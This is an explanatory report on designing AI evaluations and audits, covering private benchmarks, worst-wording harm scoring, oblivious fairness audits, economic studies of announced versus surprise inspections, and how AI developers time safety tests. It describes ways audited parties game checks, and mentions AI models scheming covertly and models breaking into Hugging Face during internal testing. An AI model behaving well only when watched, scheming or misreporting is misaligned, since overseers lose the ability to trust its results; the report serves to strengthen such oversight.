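Outsiders have to trust that the secret questions match the published description. If the questions don't match it, keeping them private can make a score less informative. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) explored this in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* by simulating 40 months of a market with six AI companies, investors, a regulator, news media and 51 groups of customers. Each company had a skill level in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. A benchmark score was a weighted average of those skills plus some noise. Customers' satisfaction was also a weighted average of the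 skills, with weights that suited their needs.

The researchers ran the market with 13 public benchmarks and then with 13 private ones. For each benchmark, they measured the gap between a company's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs that benchmark matched best. With private benchmarks, the gap shrank on 10 of the 13 and widened on three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs in which language models made the companies' decisions.

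The reason lies in an assumption about private tests, namely that they weight the skills a little differently from the public version. If *c* is a company's level of skill in an area and *w* is the weight that the test gives it, privacy changes the score by

$$\sum_i c_i \left( w_i^{\text{private}} - w_i^{\text{public}} \right),$$

summed over the six areas *i*. The clinical benchmark gave knowledge a weight of 0.65. But the 13 benchmarks together rewarded reasoning more than knowledge, so the companies had become better at reasoning. The private version moved some weight from knowledge to reasoning, and scores rose while the models served clinical customers no better. To take invented numbers, a company with a skill of 0.8 in reasoning and 0.5 in knowledge scores 0.605 if the weights are 0.35 and 0.65. With equal weights it scores 0.65.

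When the researchers gave the private benchmarks the same weights as the public ones, the pattern disappeared, so secrecy alone did not widen the gap.

This was a simulation in which the researchers set the weights themselves. They offer it as a source of hypotheses and did not test whether any real private benchmark drifts in this way. In the runs where simple rules replaced the language models, 93–96% of the effect came directly from the change in weights and hardly any from the companies' reactions. The choice of benchmarks also mattered, since the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the rule-based runs when the market opened with a test of expert knowledge.

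Based on the simulation, evaluators can still check a private set before relying on it by running several models on both the public and private questions. If models that are strong in one skill do unexpectedly better on the private set, it probably tests a different mix of skills.

### Scoring the worst version

Some tests are easy to game because they give different scores to things that do equal harm. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) studied this problem in platforms that recommend posts and videos. Suppose a regulator measures how much harmful material a platform shows to children by running an automatic detector over its recommendations. The platform can improve its score by replacing a harmful post with a paraphrase that the detector misses, even though children still see just as much harmful material.

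In one proposed fix, the auditor first publishes groups of items that mean the same thing, such as four ways of saying that one hates women. Every item in a group then gets the highest score the detector gives any of them. If the detector gives one wording 0.95 and another 0.15, both count as 0.95, so swapping one for the other gains nothing.

The researchers tested this on an invented catalogue of four harmless items and three harmful ones. Each harmful item had an easily detected version and a disguised one. The platform chose the most profitable mix that kept its average score at or below 0.20. When the auditor scored each version separately, the platform could recommend only harmful material and still pass. When the auditor gave each group the score of its worst version, 7.4% of the recommendations were harmful, compared with 14.6% when it used the group's average score.

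The method also gives the auditor a ceiling on the harm:

$$H \le \frac{M}{\alpha} + \eta.$$

*H* is the share of recommendations that are harmful, and *M* is the average worst-version score. The auditor sets α to the lowest worst-version score of any harmful group. η allows for items that the auditor has put in the wrong group or mislabelled. In the example, α is 0.85 and there are no errors, so if *M* is 0.20, at most 0.20 / 0.85, or 23.5%, of the recommendations are harmful.

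A platform could still lower its score a little without reducing harm by moving from a harmful group that scores 0.95 to one that scores 0.85, but the harm would stay within the ceiling that the lower score implies. The ceiling becomes useless if the detector misses every version of some harmful item. If α were 0.05, for example, the ceiling would be 400% of recommendations. A platform can also invent disguises that are not in the published groups. An average error rate cannot replace η, because the platform can concentrate on the few items that the auditor got wrong.

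Burnat and Davidson used only synthetic scores and did not test chatbots, but a chatbot evaluator could adapt the rule. The evaluator would collect many wordings of the same dangerous request and record a failure if the model complied with any of them. A developer could no longer improve its score by teaching the model to refuse only the most common wording. Few users try fifty wordings, so the score would overstate the risk in ordinary use. It would be better for studying determined attackers than typical customers.

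### Hiding the real questions among many others

If a company doesn't know which questions count, it can't answer only those carefully. Godinot and colleagues turned this idea into what they call an oblivious audit. A regulator could have used something like it in the Ad Library case, where Meta could see which searches mattered.

The example is a fairness audit. A company's software approves or rejects people, such as loan applicants, and the auditor compares the approval rates of two groups. The company passes if the difference, called the disparity, is below some tolerance. With 400 queries split evenly between the groups, the company can hide a disparity of 0.01 by changing two answers.

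An auditor can catch this by obtaining some of the answers independently, for example through the company's public service, and looking for differences. The chance of catching at least one changed answer is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^{k}.$$

Here *n* is the number of queries in the audit, *m* is the number of answers the company changed and *k* is the number of checks. If the company never recognises a check (*q* = 1), an auditor who places 20 checks among 400 queries has about a 10% chance of catching it when it changes two answers and about an 88% chance when it changes 40. If the company recognises one check in five (*q* = 0.8), the chances fall to about 8% and 81%.

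More checks would help but cost money, so the researchers tried to make the company change more answers. Their protocol works like this:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large pool of queries, say 2,000, that represents the people the software deals with.
2. The company runs its software on the whole pool, stores the answers in a table and sends the auditor a digital fingerprint of the table. The fingerprint does not reveal the answers, but the company can no longer alter them unnoticed.
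3. The auditor secretly picks 400 of the 2,000 queries at random, including its checks.
4. The auditor fetches those 400 answers by private information retrieval. It sends an encrypted request, and the company's server performs a calculation on the table without learning which entry the auditor wants. Only the auditor can decrypt the result.
5. The auditor confirms that the answers match the fingerprint, calculates the disparity and compares its checks.

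Retrieval takes about 28 milliseconds for a 128-megabyte table. The company learns nothing about which queries the auditor chose, and the auditor sees no more of the software's answers than in an ordinary audit.

Since the company doesn't know which 400 answers count, it has to reduce the disparity across the whole pool. It also needs a safety margin, because a random 400 may happen to look worse than the pool. Godinot and colleagues prove that the company will pass with probability at least 1 − δ if it changes this many answers:

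$$\left(|d| - \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right) N_{\min}.$$

Here *d* is the true disparity in the pool, ε is the tolerance, and δ is the risk of failure that the company accepts. The smaller group has *n*<sub>min</sub> members in the sample and *N*<sub>min</sub> in the pool. The square root is the safety margin.

The theorem gives a sufficient number of changes, not the minimum. Hiding the sample in a larger pool does not by itself make cheating easier to catch. Suppose that the disparity is 0.06 and the tolerance is 0.05. In an ordinary audit, the company changes 2 answers in 400. In the oblivious audit, it changes 10 answers in 2,000 for a roughly even chance of passing. Both are 0.5% of the answers, so 20 checks catch the cheating about 10% of the time in either audit. The company has to change a larger share only if it wants a better chance of passing. For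 a 95% chance, the margin in the formula is about 0.21, which is more than the whole disparity, so the most the company can do is remove the disparity entirely. That takes 60 changes in 2,000, which 20 checks catch about 46% of the time.

The experiments show the same thing less openly. The researchers trained simple classifiers on three data sets, covering credit card defaults, criminal reoffending and hate speech, and supposed that a company wanted to hide half of its disparity. They then used their formulas to calculate how often an auditor with 50 checks would notice:

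| Data and groups compared | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, oblivious audit | Caught, ordinary | Caught, oblivious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Reoffending, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The share of changed answers roughly doubled in each case, and so did the detection rate where it was low. But the published figures imply that in all seven settings tested, the safety margin was too large to achieve, so the company erased its whole disparity. That takes twice as many changes as erasing half, so the doubling comes from the researchers' choice of how much the company wanted to hide. A company with less to hide would have been relatively easier to catch, and the auditor would have gained almost nothing against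 one that needed to hide nearly everything.

In the hate speech row, the smaller group made up only 8% of the pool, so very few changes were enough. An auditor can reduce this weakness by sampling the groups equally.

For language models, the protocol protects only the choice of questions. The company sees the whole pool and could train on it, so each pool is good for one audit. The company must also answer all 2,000 questions, which takes about five times as much computing as answering 400. Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, so a mismatch is weaker evidence of cheating than it would be for a loan classifier. Godinot and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. Software that answered encrypted questions would remove the need for a shared pool, but it remains slow and hard to adapt to particular models.

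The oblivious audit suits systems that give yes-or-no outputs and whose developers a regulator can compel to take part. For testing chatbots' knowledge, a private question set in a sealed enclave looks more useful.

### Secrecy against openness

Most of these designs also hinder honest outsiders. Other researchers can rerun an open test, argue about whether it measures what its makers intend, and find its mistakes. A researcher discovered the problem with the CORE-Bench grader that rejected 96.12 by looking at how the test worked. If the test had been fully private, a developer in the same position would have seen a poor score but could not have shown that the grader was at fault.

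Keeping test questions secret can also hide conflicts of interest. The public cannot see whether a private test favours the evaluator's clients. Nor can it tell who has seen the questions, as mathematicians discovered when they learned that OpenAI had most of FrontierMath. Truong and colleagues report that some people would therefore publish everything and keep adding new questions to deal with contamination, while others think secrecy is the only protection against models that can memorise almost anything.

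For a test that decides whether a model is safe to release, secrecy has the better case. Researchers have measured contamination many times, and an open test cannot recover once a model has learned it. The damage from secrecy is easier to repair, because an evaluator can reveal a good deal about a test without revealing its live questions:

- **Publish a sample.** NIST suggests sharing data on a representative subset of tasks while keeping a held-out set. Readers can judge the style and quality of the questions, although developers can also train on the style.
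- **Publish retired questions.** Once a question is out of use, outsiders can look for faults in it and correct old scores. If the evaluator published a digital fingerprint of the whole set before testing, they can also confirm that these were the questions it used. The evaluator has to retire close variants at the same time.
- **Publish evidence that people can solve them.** According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public independently solved every task that made it into ARC-AGI-2. A faulty puzzle would rarely pass that check, and nobody had to release the puzzles to report it.
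- **Publish the method.** Where transcripts must stay private, NIST recommends disclosing the test settings and how the evaluator looked for cheating. MLCommons intends to record who wrote each prompt, when and why, and to publish its rules for retiring them.
- **Let a few outsiders in.** ARC Prize has three academics review its methods and security, though not individual results. An evaluator could go further and let reviewers who have signed a confidentiality agreement inspect the live questions.

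*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes test sets that a model can answer but cannot learn from, by exploiting differences between how models run and how they train. Evaluators could publish such sets freely. The paper is mainly a call for research, and until someone develops a method that works across different models, evaluators will have to decide which questions to reveal and when.

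## How a known test date changes behaviour

A company that knows the date of an audit can prepare for it even if the questions are secret, for instance by adding monitoring staff that week. The auditors will then see a well-run operation and report it truthfully. Economists have studied this problem for decades, but their field evidence comes from nursing homes, restaurants and air monitors, not AI companies.

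### Announced and surprise visits

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares announced and secret police patrols. If the police announce where they will park, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If the police keep their positions secret, drivers may slow down along the whole road. But if patrols are so few that drivers will probably get away with speeding, secrecy slows nobody, and the police do better to announce a few spots so that drivers slow down at those.

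In an invented example, a factory chooses in each of ten periods whether to run its smoke filters. Running them costs 0.4 per period, and an inspection while they are off costs 1. The factory will run the filters whenever the chance of an inspection is above 40%.

If the inspector makes three visits in ten periods on secret, random dates, the chance of a visit is 30% in every period. Switching off the filters costs the factory 0.3 on average and saves 0.4, so it never runs them. If the inspector announces the three dates, the factory runs the filters on those dates. With five visits, secrecy works better, because random dates raise the chance of a visit to 50% and the factory runs the filters in all ten periods, compared with only five if the dates are announced.

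An inspector with three visits can do even better by announcing that all three will fall within the first seven periods. Each of those periods then has a three in seven, or 43%, chance of a visit, so the factory runs the filters for all seven.

| Number of visits | Clean periods if dates are random across all ten | Clean periods if dates are announced | Clean periods if dates are random within an announced window |
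|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 (window of two periods) |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 (window of seven) |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 (no narrower window needed) |

In a related result, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) showed in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that occasional bursts of heavy surveillance can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime.

The example assumes that the factory plans all ten periods in advance. If it could react to visits as they happened, it would switch the filters off for good after the last one. The inspector can prevent this by deciding at random in each period whether to visit, though the number of visits will then vary.

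Lazear's argument also assumes that an inspection detects only what is happening at that moment, so each period can be treated separately. The number of visits needed depends on the penalty too. If the penalty for getting caught were 3 instead of 1, two random visits would be enough to keep the filters running throughout.

Lazear applied the reasoning to school exams. Pupils who find learning hard may give up if an exam could cover anything, just as the factory ignored three random visits. It is better to tell them exactly what the exam will cover, because they will at least learn that. Pupils who learn easily will study the whole subject if they cannot predict the questions.

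### When the inspector also wants information

A filter can be switched on or off in a moment, but a school or clinic gets better or worse over months. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality is either high or low. Effort makes high quality more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Customers cannot see the firm's quality, so its earnings depend on its reputation, which is the probability the public assigns to its quality being high. An inspection reveals the true quality to everyone.

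The firm keeps working hard only if the next inspection will probably come before the effects of today's work wear off. The condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-(r+\lambda)(T-t)}\right] \ge q, \qquad q = \frac{k(r+\lambda)}{\lambda}.$$

Here *t* is the current time, *T* is the date of the next inspection, *r* is the rate at which the firm discounts future income, λ is the rate at which quality changes, and *k* is the cost of effort. The left side falls as the next inspection gets further away.

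The condition has to hold at every moment. On a fixed schedule it is hardest to meet on the day after an inspection, when the next one is furthest off. The inspector therefore has to set a gap short enough to motivate the firm even on that day, and for the rest of the cycle the firm has more incentive than it needs. Random visits at a constant rate give it just enough incentive every day. The longest workable gap and the lowest workable random rate are

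$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{r+\lambda}\ln\frac{1}{q}, \qquad \text{rate} = (r+\lambda)\,\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

In one illustration, Varas and colleagues set *r* to 0.1, λ to 1 and *k* to 0.2. If the unit of time is a year, an inspector with a fixed schedule has to visit at least every 16.5 months. An inspector who comes at random needs to visit only every 39 months on average, which is fewer than half as many visits.

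But random visits are a poor way to gather information, because some will come soon after the previous one, when quality has hardly had time to change. A regulator who uses the results to steer pupils towards better schools learns more from evenly spaced reviews. If the regulator values this information enough to review schools often, the reviews also give schools enough reason to keep up their effort, and surprise adds nothing. Periodic reviews are best when information is the main aim or inspections are cheap. Random visits at a constant rate are best when the regulator cares only about effort, and the case for some randomness grows as inspections become more expensive or effort becomes more burdensome for schools.

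When both aims matter, the best policy can combine scheduled and random inspections. After each inspection, a firm gets a holiday of fixed length. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects a fraction of these firms and puts the rest in a pool, from which it picks firms at random however long they have been waiting. With the numbers above and a six-month holiday, the regulator would inspect about 21% of firms at six months, and the others would wait a further 39 months on average. The average gap between visits would be about 37 months, so this policy would need only slightly more visits than a purely random one.

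These results rest on several assumptions:

- The firm pays no fines. Varas and colleagues expect that modest fines would shift the balance towards fixed reviews, because the firm would need less additional motivation.
- The inspector sticks to the announced policy. An inspector who promises random visits and then skips them to save money will lose the effect.
- The inspector wants full effort at all times, and each inspection reveals the firm's quality exactly.
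- Quality lasts for a while but can change. If it lasts only a very short time, random visits are best even for a regulator who values information, because a firm could easily look good on one known day.
- Inspections cost the firm nothing. If they are a burden, the regulator can use their frequency as a reward. In the United Kingdom, inspectors have visited inadequate schools every two years and outstanding ones every five.

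### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

In the cases so far, a firm that has slacked can make up for it before the inspector arrives, but economists have also modelled work in which that is impossible. A worker on a project can shirk without the inspector seeing. An inspection reveals any shirking since the start, and a worker who fails it loses the project. The project can also end in a breakthrough, which only work can bring, or a breakdown, which only shirking can cause. The inspector wants the cheapest timing that keeps the worker from shirking throughout.

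If effort mainly speeds up breakthroughs, as in a start-up or a research project, fixed dates are best. A team that works hard will often succeed before a late inspection, so the inspection is not needed, while a team that shirks will probably still be there when the date comes. If effort mainly prevents breakdowns, as with guards at a nuclear plant, random visits at a constant rate are best. A guard who shirks may cause a breakdown long before a distant inspection, so only the chance of a visit soon has much effect.

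Suppose that shirking for ever, with no inspections, would be worth twice as much to the worker as working. The cost of random inspections divided by the cost of fixed ones is then

$$\frac{2^{D} - 1}{D}, \qquad D = \frac{\lambda_G + r}{\lambda_B + r},$$

where λ<sub>G</sub> is the rate at which work brings breakthroughs, λ<sub>B</sub> is the rate at which shirking causes breakdowns, and *r* is the discount rate. (The formula holds for values of *D* up to 2.) If *D* is 2, random inspections cost 50% more than fixed ones. If *D* is one half, they cost about 17% less. If the project has neither breakthroughs nor breakdowns, *D* is 1 and the two cost the same.

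That tie is the most useful result for anyone planning an audit. It suggests that surprise helps in the models of Lazear and of Varas and colleagues because firms in those models can repair their records before a visit. When evidence of shirking lasts, the inspector will find it whether or not the worker knew the date. When the worker can quickly get rid of the evidence, as a pupil can by cramming the night before an exam, random inspections become the best choice.

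If shirking only sometimes leaves a trace, a second inspection soon after the first mostly repeats it, so the inspector should space them out. Fixed dates then suit some preventive work too. Where effort prevents breakdowns at a high enough rate, the best plan is a period without inspections followed by random ones.

### Nursing homes

Most firms are hard to observe between inspections, but US nursing homes report their staffing for each day, and government records show when their patients die. State inspectors arrive unannounced, but they must visit each home at least every 15 months and about once a year on average, so a home can guess roughly when they will come. About 74% of inspections take place 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one.

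Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, combined staffing figures for 2017–2019 and measures of care, such as how many patients received antipsychotic drugs, into a single index of effort. Effort jumped in the week of an inspection and declined over the next 20 weeks, when inspectors may return to check that the home has fixed its faults. It stayed low in the middle of the cycle, then climbed from about week 35 as the next inspection became likely.

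Patient survival followed the same pattern. An increase in effort of one standard deviation was associated with 5.4% fewer deaths. But outside the inspection week, effort varied by only about 0.15 standard deviations over the cycle, so the resulting change in deaths was under 1%.

Changes in the mix of patients, such as homes admitting sicker people in quiet weeks, do not seem to explain the curve. The researchers predicted each patient's survival from information recorded before admission, and the average prediction hardly changed over the inspection cycle. Homes in states with shorter cycles also raised their effort sooner, which is consistent with a response to the risk of a visit.

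The researchers then built a model of how homes choose their effort and used it to simulate other timetables with the same number of inspections. They measured the regulator's information on a scale from 0% (no inspections) to 100% (knowing each home's current quality exactly).

| Timing, with a visit about every 53 weeks | Lives saved per year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's information in an average week |
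|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | 771 | 56.3% |
| Current system, partly predictable | 886 | 56.3% |
| Same chance of a visit every week | 978 | 54.8% |

Making inspection dates unpredictable saved 92 more lives a year than the current system, about as many as 10% more inspections would save (12% in the 2025 version of the study). The regulator lost little information, and would have to value each percentage point of information at about 62 lives a year to prefer the current timetable. Increasing the number of inspections by a quarter saved a further 247 lives a year when homes could not predict the dates, compared with 202 when the dates were fixed.

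Researchers observed the rise and fall in effort, but the estimate of 92 lives comes from a simulation. No state has tried fully random dates, and homes might take years to learn that visits no longer follow the old pattern. The estimate also depends on the finding that effort rises quickly when the risk of a visit goes from zero to slight, and more slowly after that. This is why spreading the same risk evenly over the year raises average effort.

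### Kitchens, air monitors and audit firms

Some firms need very little notice to change their behaviour. Los Angeles County inspects food outlets without warning, but many of them share a building, such as a hotel or a food court. When an inspector visits several of these outlets on the same day, all but the first can learn of the visit beforehand. In *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, Makofske (2018) compared each outlet's results on such days with its results on days when it was the only one inspected, using data from 9,545 inspections of 1,913 outlets between October 2015 and March 2018.

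Inspectors found 7.75% more violations, and 16.3% more of the most serious kind, when an outlet was the only one they visited that day. The absolute difference was small, at 0.28 more violations per inspection on top of an average of 3.59, and one more of the most serious kind in about every 36 inspections. The true effect of warning may be larger, since the first outlet visited on a day with several inspections gets no warning either. But an inspector with several kitchens to see may look less closely at each, which would produce the same pattern even if no outlet hid anything. The comparison does not separate the two explanations.

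The US Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites measure particulate pollution only every sixth day and publishes the calendar in advance, so polluters can learn the monitoring dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared monitored days with the days in between, using satellite readings from 2001 to 2013. Particulate pollution around these sites was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap was more than 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit.

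Zou's design is stronger than the restaurant comparison because hardly anything else runs on a six-day cycle. The gap disappeared at sites that had stopped monitoring, and sites that monitored every day had none. The gap seems to come from pollution cuts on monitored days, not from polluters saving their dirtiest work for other days. Local governments, which face penalties when a county breaks the limit, may have helped arrange these cuts. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, they were 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning on a monitored day. These warnings ask people to pollute less and would benefit residents just as much on the other five days.

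An organisation may also predict which piece of its work an inspector will choose. Large audit firms inspect samples of their own audits. Aobdia and Petacchi report in *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?* that the partners in charge could predict when an inspection would come and which of their audits it would cover, and that their teams concentrated their effort on that audit. The inspectors worked for the same firm, so internal checks can be as predictable as outside ones.

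Operators can switch off the monitors they run. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 US pollution monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

### Where the date made little difference

Known test dates do not always matter. Zou found almost no gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days when a county's air had recently been good. Its government and factories then had little to fear from one more reading. In the nursing-home study, the survival of long-stay residents barely changed over the inspection cycle. Most of the effect on survival came from patients in the first 90 days of a stay, who are more likely to die and so depend more on the quality of care.

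Inspection results can also stay useful when everyone prepares for them. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that US nursing homes respond strategically to inspections, so the ratings probably misstate the homes' absolute quality. But the ratings still predicted which homes were better. Like inflated AI scores, they are good enough for comparing options but not for judging whether any of them is safe.

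None of these studies randomly assigned some firms to announced inspections and others to surprise ones, which would be the direct test. One randomised comparison that Varas and colleagues cite found 9.4% fewer injuries at US companies that received random safety inspections than at companies that received none. This shows that inspections work, but not whether surprise made the difference.

### When the results apply to an AI developer

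A developer will behave better than usual for auditors only if it has something to gain. The air-pollution results suggest that this incentive is strongest close to a limit. A company whose monitoring only just meets its own safety policy has more reason to prepare for an audit than one that meets the policy easily.

For a known date to matter, the developer must also be able to raise its effort for the test and lower it afterwards. Much safety work can be changed this quickly. A company can assign more people to read flagged conversations, tighten its filters or restrict what its internal agents may do, then undo all of it the following week. A trained model's capabilities are fixed in each checkpoint. If a checkpoint can explain how to make a dangerous virus on Monday, it can still do so on Friday, so a surprise biology test would give about the same score as an announced one. For tests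 like that, private questions and repeat checks through a customer account protect the result better than a secret date.

The date of a test also matters little unless something changes between tests. If a company never altered its model, filters, tools or staffing, one thorough test would be enough. Developers change all of these often, sometimes within days, so a result can go out of date before the next test. In that case, the reasoning of Varas and colleagues favours surprise tests, because a company can prepare for a known day without staying prepared.

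How far back auditors can see matters as much as either condition. A kitchen can throw out spoiled food minutes before the inspector arrives, and nobody will know it was there. But if a developer keeps complete logs that its staff cannot alter, auditors who arrive in March can see that nobody read the alerts in January. A surprise visit would then add little, so auditors should negotiate for protected logs before they ask for the right to arrive unannounced. If the logs have gaps or staff can edit them, the developer can hide lapses much as the kitchen can.

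## Choosing when to test an AI model

An AI developer and its outside testers can time their tests in five main ways: before each release, at fixed intervals, after a triggering event such as a security breach, at random without notice, or continuously. They can also agree on a single test with no promise to repeat it, as METR and Anthropic did for their three-week pilot in March 2026. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer may be most willing to agree to one-off tests when it expects a good result.

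| Timing | Who controls the date | What the developer can prepare | What goes unseen | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before each release | The developer, which picks the launch date | The version it hands over, the filters and the paperwork | Use by its own staff before launch, and changes afterwards | Moderate, but it falls in the busiest weeks |
| Fixed intervals | A law, contract or policy, often with some room for the developer to choose | Staffing, documents and monitoring for a known week | Lapses between tests that leave no record | Predictable, and each test can reuse earlier arrangements |
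| After a trigger | Usually the developer, which sees the event first | Little after a sudden incident, more if it can delay declaring one | Slow changes that never set off the trigger | Uneven, but it sends scarce evaluators where they matter most |
| At random, without notice | The evaluator | Only what it can keep up all the time | Short lapses between visits | High, because access and staff must always be ready |
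| Continuously | Nobody needs to set one | What staff say and write near the evaluators | Whatever the evaluators don't look at | Highest in staff time, with no repeated set-up |

### Before each release

The developer usually decides when a pre-release test happens because it controls when to launch and when to hand over the model. It can also delay the test until the model is ready. This does little harm to tests for dangerous capabilities, but a pre-release test provides little evidence of how well the company will monitor the model after release.

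A test timed to a model's release can also come too late. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still under internal test, so a check at launch would have come after the break-in. A model meant only for a company's own staff may never get a pre-release test from outsiders. Charnock and colleagues also discuss scheming, in which a model seems to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal. They describe signs of it that increase during training and then disappear. An evaluator who sees only the finished model would miss the signs that earlier checkpoints had shown.

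Other problems appear only after release. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that users change their behaviour in response to a system and find unplanned uses for it. One of their examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot launched in 2016 that users quickly taught to post offensive messages. Even a model that stays the same can become more capable in practice as people find better prompts and build better software around it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats the result of a one-time capability test as a lower bound.

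### At fixed intervals

A fixed schedule makes testing independent of launches. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models and safeguards every three to six months, whether or not it has released anything. Each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" at most 30 days before publication. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, though not of whether the outcomes were good.

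The range gives Anthropic a three-month window in which to choose a date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August came six months after the February one, the longest gap the range allows. A company could use that freedom to choose a favorable date. The policy partly addresses this by requiring each report to discuss noteworthy cases in which safeguards departed from the previous description, even temporarily. A company that cut its monitoring in May and restored it in July would have to disclose this in August. Unless an outsider can check the records, the requirement works only if the company notices the lapse and admits it.

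OpenAI's interval is looser. Every six months it decides whether to update the report on its most capable models, and it considers an update unnecessary in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's Code of Practice.

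So the six-month date is a deadline for a decision, which need not lead to a test. OpenAI also reviews the framework at least every 12 months, but that review doesn't cover the models.

State laws also set intervals. Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028. Charnock and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires companies to report their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal AI use every quarter by default.

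Short intervals between tests can make the tests worse. In 2024 Anthropic's policy called for new evaluations every three months, and the company finished one round three days late. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy changes that the extra days let its staff get better performance out of the model, which made the evaluations more accurate. The company then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This reason is plausible because a hurried test of dangerous skills tends to give too low a score. But Anthropic made the change itself, and it halved the number of tests the policy guaranteed.

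### After a triggering event

Triggers aim tests at the moments when an earlier result has probably gone out of date. Charnock and colleagues suggest large gains in capability, new tools or permissions for internal agents, changes to monitoring, serious incidents and the failure of a safeguard. Current company policies contain several triggers:

| Trigger | What the company promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed | An analysis of that model's risks, outside the usual schedule |
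| Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than those it has publicly analysed | The same kind of analysis within 30 days |
| OpenAI has reason to think that its grounds for accepting a model's risks no longer hold, for example after further training or a serious incident | A new risk assessment and, as appropriate, an updated report |
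| A model reaches OpenAI's "High" capability threshold | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| A model under development reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold | Safeguards during development too, whatever the release plans |

The two capability thresholds come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Crossing one sets off safeguards, so someone must already have tested the model to know that it crossed the threshold. Both kinds of trigger came up in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical threshold for hacking.

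OpenAI has since argued for a checkpoint well before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with alignment tests at the internal stage. If OpenAI includes outsiders in these checks, they could see a model before the company's staff depend on it.

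Triggers usually work only if the developer reports them. Anthropic's 30 days run from when it determines that an internal model is riskier, not from when staff start using the model, so a slow determination delays everything after it. The company and its evaluators may also disagree about whether an event was serious enough to trigger a test. Some triggers, such as incidents, occur only after harm has been done.

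Vague wording in the companies' policies adds to the problem. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. They found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its word. The companies have since revised their policies, but OpenAI still writes that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests at trigger points. An evaluator who wants a dependable trigger should put it in the contract, with a deadline counted from the triggering event.

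### At random, without notice

Surprise visits are normal for nuclear safeguards, food and drug factories and British restaurants. If AI audits worked this way, the developer would know that a visit could come within an agreed period, but not when. Charnock and colleagues accept that surprise visits would show ordinary conditions more accurately and give developers a reason to keep up good practice, but do not make them part of their main recommendation.

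Their first objection is that surprise testing burdens the company. Before evaluators can enter, the company has to vet them, issue laptops, arrange supervision and give them access to its systems. Staff would have to drop their work at short notice, and the company might have to pause or change a large training run. A developer that can refuse outside testing may well refuse this kind. Their second objection is that surprise adds little when the thing being tested is hard to change quickly, such as a checkpoint's skills.

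Cost is a weaker argument against surprise checks once evaluators already have desks and laptops in the building. A check could be as simple as asking to see the alerts from a randomly chosen day. Surprise checks therefore probably make more sense as part of a long engagement than as separate visits.

### A simulation of known and secret dates

The economic studies of inspection dates concern firms such as nursing homes and polluters. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated the problem for digital regulation, with European rules for AI and online platforms in mind. A company reports a figure to an auditor in each of 12 rounds, which stand for six-monthly reports over six years. The true figure lies between 0 and 1 and wanders a little from round to round. In audited rounds the auditor learns the truth and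 flags the report if

$$|\text{reported} - \text{true}| > 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where *p* is the reported figure and *n* is the number of cases behind it. The right-hand side allows for chance, so it is larger for small samples.

The researchers programmed five ways of misreporting:

- **Delay.** The company reports the figure from two rounds ago.
- **Constant exaggeration.** It adds five percentage points every time.
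- **Cherry-picking.** It makes five defensible estimates and reports the highest.
- **Shrinking the sample.** When the true figure is low, it cuts the sample from 1,000 cases to 100 and adds five points.
- **Exaggeration between audits.** It reports honestly in the rounds it knows the auditor will check and adds five points in all the others.

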